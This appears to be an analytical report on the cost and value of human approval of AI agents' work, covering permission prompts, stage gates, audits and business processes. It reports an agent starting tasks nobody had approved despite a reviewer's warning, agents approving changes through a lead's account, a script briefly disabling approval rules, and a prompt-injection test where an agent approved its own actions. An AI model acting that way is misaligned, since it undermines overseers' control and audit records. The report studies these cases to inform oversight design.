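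Developers would list their tasks before random assignment, as in METR's trials. They would have the agent in both conditions, so fewer should refuse to take part. Those who normally work in bypass mode might still leave out long tasks to avoid doing them with approval prompts. Researchers could reduce this problem by drawing tasks from each developer's existing list. Some participants would also save broad allow-rules or switch the prompts off. Their results should still count towards their assigned condition, because otherwise the group with prompts would consist of the people who mind them least.

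Switching approval prompts on or off for whole days would be better than switching them for single tasks, because a prompt from one agent can delay the same developer's other agents.

The trial would have to record elapsed time, human minutes and errors together, because any one of them alone can be misleading. In the first section's invented example, 40 prompts add almost 47 minutes to a task but take less than 7 minutes of attention. Suppose that without prompts, one task in five goes wrong and takes a person 30 minutes to repair, an average of 6 minutes per task. The prompts would then add almost no human time overall, although the task would finish about 40 minutes later.

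Human minutes are the hardest of the three to record. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated them for seven METR staff from the messages they typed to Claude Code. Those messages don't show whether someone spent the gap between two of them reading or doing something else. Screen recordings, along with the times when each approval prompt appeared and when the developer turned to it, would separate the time spent on a prompt from the time it sat unnoticed. The count should also include the time colleagues spend reviewing the pull request, since they may have to find faults that an approval prompt would have stopped.

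A trial could measure errors by running hidden tests on the finished code and having experienced engineers review it without knowing which condition it came from. Engineers could also check the commands the agent ran, since a leaked password may leave no trace in the code. Refusals of harmless commands should count as errors too, because they slow the agent without preventing any harm.

If task times vary as much as in METR's first trial, about 360 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in time. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 1,300 tasks, and switching conditions by the day would raise both numbers. If one task in 200 produced a dangerous command, even 1,300 tasks would yield only six or seven. The researchers would have to plant more, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers, but rarely enough that developers don't start to expect them.

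## Approval at fixed stages, in software projects and in business processes

A permission prompt stops an agent before a single action. The alternative is a stage gate, where the agent works through a whole stage without prompts and a person approves the result before the next stage begins. The result may be a plan, a finished draft, or a step about to take effect outside the company, such as a payment or a message to a customer.

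Stage gates usually stop the agent less often but give the user more to read at each stop. In the first section's invented example, 40 prompts delayed a task by almost 47 minutes and took 6 minutes 40 seconds of the user's attention. Suppose three stage gates replace them, and the user takes 60 seconds to notice each request and 3 minutes to read it. The delay falls to 12 minutes, but the user spends 9 minutes reading. If the user has moved on to other work and takes 15 minutes to notice each request, the three gates delay the task by 54 minutes, more than the 40 prompts did.

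A mistake can also do more damage between stage gates, because the agent may build on it for a whole stage before anyone checks the work. This is a reason to put a gate at the plan, when there is little to redo. With a gate at the finished draft, a mistake means more work to redo, but the person can judge a result instead of a prediction.

### Stage gates in seven projects

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied stage gates in seven of their own projects, all run with Claude Code. The projects contained nine pieces of work, including Python programs, a numerical solver, books and the paper itself.

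The agent first writes four documents: a record of what to build and why, a specification, a plan and a task list. The user has to approve each one in words before the agent may start the next. The agent then carries out the tasks without asking for approval. After each block of tasks, it has to compare the project's files with an earlier inventory and stop if it finds a change not listed in the tasks. In the final stage, it archives the documents and proposes lessons for later projects. The user has to approve these lessons too.

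With four documents each, the nine pieces of work needed at least 36 approvals. Approving every planned task separately would have meant 581.

Abdo and Brom don't report how often the user sent a document back or how long approvals took. In the logs, one book revision took eight rounds over fifteen days and one video program took nine rounds over six days, but those periods include both the agent's work and pauses of every kind.

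The study counts refusals in one case, where the agent proposed eight lessons from a finished project one at a time and the two researchers approved three and refused five. In another project they approved all the proposed lessons together. Five out of eight is a larger share than the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse or the 39% of plans they reject, but eight decisions by the people who designed the workflow are too few to establish a rate.

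A second agent also reviewed the documents. In the four projects with surviving review reports, it reported a defect serious enough to block approval in the first version of 15 out of 20 documents. Only 5 of its 111 reviews reported no defects, although its instructions describe that as the expected result most of the time. Nobody checked how many of the defects were real, so it is unclear whether first drafts are often unfit for approval or the reviewing agent is too strict.

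Approving a plan limits an agent only if the agent keeps to it. The main agent ran 247 of the file checks and flagged undeclared changes in 11. It should have stopped each time, but the check stopped the work in only four. Most of the flagged changes were harmless, and six of the 11 came from software that synchronises files with the cloud. Such false alarms can wear people down, as permission prompts do. After one false alarm, the researchers told the agent to carry on without asking at each step.

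In another project, the main agent bypassed an approval gate. It asked the researchers whether to keep the original pictures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. Their reply was ambiguous, but the agent took it as consent and added four tasks to the task list they had approved. The reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the main agent edited them and started the work anyway. The researchers later ordered it to restore the original pictures.

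Almost all of the workflow's rules are instructions for the agent to follow, so no separate program could have blocked those four tasks. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which one agent was told to stop after 30 repetitions but reached 67, while loops with a limit in the program code stayed within it.

The study has no comparison group without gates, so it can't show whether the gates slowed the work or prevented mistakes. The researchers were also the workflow's only users, and Claude Code analysed logs it had written.

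### Approvals that an agent submitted

A change can also pass an approval gate with a flawless record even though no human is known to have decided to approve it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software, where Manji is the technical lead and one of three engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how it protects customers' data, and planned to offer a second person's approval of each change as evidence.

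From 3 October 2026, GitHub required every change to the main branch to pass the automated tests and be approved from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges up to 16 October met both conditions. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from the technical lead's account, and an agent had submitted it. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried a marker showing that an agent had helped to write them.

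The company had set up the agent to review colleagues' changes, check that the tests had passed and approve the changes through the technical lead's account. An auditor would therefore see 71 ordinary approvals by the lead. Sometimes the agent was passing on a decision he had made, and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which was which, so nobody can now work out how many of the 71 approvals lacked a human decision, though the number is probably above zero.

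The other 192 merges had an approval from one of the two engineers' accounts. One engineer reported that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings and decided whether to approve. This human decision involves less reading than an auditor might assume.

The agents could also switch the gate off, because the lead's account could change its settings. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Over five days, 17 changes entered the protected branches without meeting the rule, nearly all of them under a declared emergency. Thirteen of them received approval later, and the other four never did.

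The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour before 28 September to 21.7 hours afterwards, while merges rose from 45.4 to 128.8 a week. Manji does not attribute either change to the gate, because the company also began merging changes one at a time, reorganised its tests and worked through a backlog in the same weeks.

His data do show one source of extra waiting. When an author adds to a pull request after its approval, GitHub cancels the approval and someone has to approve it again. This happened 106 times, on a quarter of the pull requests. In 29 of these cases, the author had only brought the change up to date with the main branch. One engineer described approving an unchanged pull request again as "close to zero effort", but the change still has to wait for someone to do it.

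To restore the gate's purpose, Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people, but he has not tested this. Since September, however, GitHub has let its Copilot reviewer submit approvals that count towards the required number, so a team can meet an approval rule without involving a person.

### Three ways to involve a person in a business process

Agents also answer customers, check invoices and prepare insurance requests. In October, Anthropic began extending auto mode to most Claude apps, so when an agent should ask for approval now matters to many people who don't write code. Mistakes in their work are often harder to spot than in code, because no test shows within minutes whether the agent handled an invoice or an insurance request correctly.

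Companies involve people in agents' work in three easily confused ways. A person may approve each action before the agent takes it, the agent may handle routine cases alone and hand difficult ones to a person, or a person may check a sample of finished cases afterwards.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of all three, drawn from interviews with 20 teams. At one company, an agent recommends how to keep computer systems running, and engineers decide whether to carry out its advice. At another, an agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. A second model rates the reliability of each of the agent's answers, sends the doubtful ones to experts and sends a random sample of the others to people too.

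The three arrangements take very different amounts of human time. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) measured how quickly people and language models review legal invoices. Experienced lawyers took about 195 seconds per invoice, experienced reviewers without a law degree about 317, and the models between 4 and 21. The study didn't test people approving a model's work, but its times can illustrate the difference. Suppose a model reviews 100 invoices, and a lawyer takes the full 195 seconds for each one he or she checks.

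| Arrangement | Lawyer's time | Errors that nobody checks for before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer approves every invoice | 5 h 25 min | none |
| Model hands over the 10 it is least sure of | 32 min | those in the other 90 |
| Lawyer checks 10 at random after payment | 32 min | all of them |

If a person must approve every invoice, the model saves human time only if checking its work is quicker than starting from scratch. A lawyer who glances at each invoice for 20 seconds would finish in 33 minutes, but would probably miss many errors.

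Having the model refer ten uncertain invoices to a person works only if they include the ones it got wrong. Random checks don't depend on the model's judgement, but they come too late to stop a payment and find few individual errors. If the model missed errors in five of the 100 invoices, a random sample of ten would miss all five 58% of the time. But over many batches, a company could use the samples to estimate the model's error rate, which it needs to know before it can safely drop the other checks.

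### How many steps agents take on their own

Pan and colleagues also surveyed people who build agents, between July and October 2025. Of 60 respondents whose agents were in use or being piloted, 68% said the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, including 47% who said fewer than five. Because the sample is small, the true share for the 68% figure could plausibly be between about 55% and 80%. The researchers recruited mainly through their own networks and events at Berkeley, so the respondents may not be typical.

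Intervening can also mean answering a question or correcting a mistake, so the figures don't measure how many agents need approval. They also don't measure how long people take to respond. In the same study, 74% of respondents rely on people to evaluate their agents, but that includes checks during development and doesn't mean that people approve 74% of the agents' work.

Many of these agents don't need to respond quickly. Two thirds of respondents accept response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams have agents that can work in the background. Some of these agents can work overnight, and a wait for approval hardly matters if nobody needs the result before morning.

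For more urgent work, waiting for approval can remove most of an agent's speed advantage. Some teams said that agents that take minutes are still ten times as fast as people. At that ratio, an agent would need 10 minutes for a task that takes a person 100, but an hour's wait for sign-off would bring the total to 70 minutes, making the agent only 1.4 times as fast.

In its February study, Anthropic looked at 998,481 actions that agents took through its public API. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. The 73% does not measure human involvement in business agents specifically, because nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most.

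Like Anthropic's figures for simple and complex tasks, the 73% is an upper limit, because it may include agents that handle text written by people but have no human supervision, such as one that screens users' comments. The figure may also leave out some human approval. If an agent drafts a letter and an employee approves it later in another program, Anthropic can't see the approval. Stage gates are therefore the kind of human involvement its data are most likely to miss.

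### Approving only what is hard to undo

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked for approval only before those actions would stop once every 125 actions on average.

That would require recognising irreversible actions reliably. If a check caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the agent would stop once every 56 actions, and more than half of the stops would be unnecessary. Irreversible actions are probably also more common in many business processes, because an agent that edits code can undo many of its changes, while one that writes to customers may send something with every task.

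*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system that tries to limit approval in this way while an agent uses websites for a person. The developer assigns each type of action to one of three groups. The agent always asks before actions that can't be undone, such as uploading a file, and never asks before harmless ones, such as scrolling. The third group includes clicking a button, which could be harmless or irreversible, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

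Twelve people tried the system. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while four wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive for the agent to request approval for a plan it had changed at their request. The sample was small and the session lasted only an hour, but the responses suggest that people object mainly to approval requests when little is at stake or they have already made the decision.

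*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice for agents that run scientific computations on shared computers. Users can require approval for actions that change something. Neither project measured how much time its approach saves compared with requiring approval for every action.

The person's approval also has to come through a channel the agent can't use. In a test of Magentic-UI with its protections switched off, researchers hid instructions in a web page and got the agent to log into its own control page and approve its actions. With the normal settings, none of the 24 attack scenarios succeeded. The start-up's agents didn't need an attack to do something similar, because they already worked through the technical lead's account.

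### Asking a person for help

An agent that asks for help usually needs information rather than permission. Anthropic found that 35% of Claude Code's self-initiated stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to request approval or confirmation before an action. Counting every stop as an approval gate would therefore exaggerate how often agents wait for permission and overlook the benefit of the other stops.

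*Magentic-UI* measured part of that benefit on 162 general research questions. Working alone, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. The researchers added a simulated user, a language model that could see a human-written plan for solving each question. This model could comment on the agent's plan, help when the agent got stuck and supply an answer if the agent gave none. The share of correct answers rose to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions.

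Those requests account for less than half of the gain. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, or about 35 more correct answers, but the requests came on only about 16 of the 162 questions (10%). At least 19 of the additional correct answers must have come from comments on the plan or from the simulated user's own final answers, which it gave on 18% of the questions.

A real person would not usually have a written solution or reply immediately, and the experiment didn't measure how long people would need. The experiment still suggests that someone with relevant knowledge can help a lot at the planning stage, before the agent has spent time on a poor approach.

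### Handing over customer chats at Alibaba

In August 2024, Alibaba ran a field experiment with 647 customer-service workers on Taobao, its online marketplace. It randomly assigned 302 to supervise an agent that answered simpler, standardised questions, while continuing to handle all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 worked without the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats from the experiment.

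The agent sent its messages without prior approval. A worker took over when monitoring software warned that a chat was going badly, or when the worker noticed a problem first. The experiment compares an agent that hands over difficult cases with people working alone, so it does not measure the effect of requiring approval for each message.

Chats became shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to contact the company again about the same problem. Ratings fell substantially for the chats simple enough for the agent, but these made up less than a tenth of the total. Workers also switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, so an agent can help even with chats it doesn't handle. Across all chats, service became faster without a material change in quality.

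A company that measured only handling time would have missed the lower ratings. Ratings are also an incomplete measure, because customers rated only 17% of chats.

Handing a chat to a worker worked well when the agent had met a technical problem it couldn't solve, and less well when the software called the worker because the customer was upset. With upset customers, workers wrote fewer messages and did less to look for a solution. Customers' moods were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may be because angry customers are harder to satisfy.

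Wang and colleagues found better results when workers stepped in on their own initiative, and concluded that taking over earlier helps. That is plausible, but the workers may also have picked the chats that were easiest to save. Pay may have mattered too. Workers seem to have earned a fixed amount for each chat simple enough for the agent, and a quality bonus only on the others, so they had little financial reason to spend time on a difficult takeover.

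### Measuring the cost of a sign-off

None of these studies measured how long a refund, a payment or a purchase order takes with and without a person's approval. The coding figures are no substitute, because approving a refund involves different knowledge, risks and deadlines from approving a command or a pull request.

A company could use a design like Alibaba's to measure how much approval slows its agent. The same agent would handle every refund request, and each request would be randomly assigned to one of three arrangements: employees approve the refund before payment, the agent hands only uncertain cases to employees, or employees check a sample afterwards. A separate group of employees would work under each arrangement, so that a queue for approval in one group wouldn't slow the others.

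The company would record how long customers waited, how many minutes employees spent and how much money went to the wrong people. Experienced staff would also need to recheck a random sample of requests from all three groups, without knowing which arrangement had applied to each. Otherwise, an arrangement with few checks would appear to have few errors.
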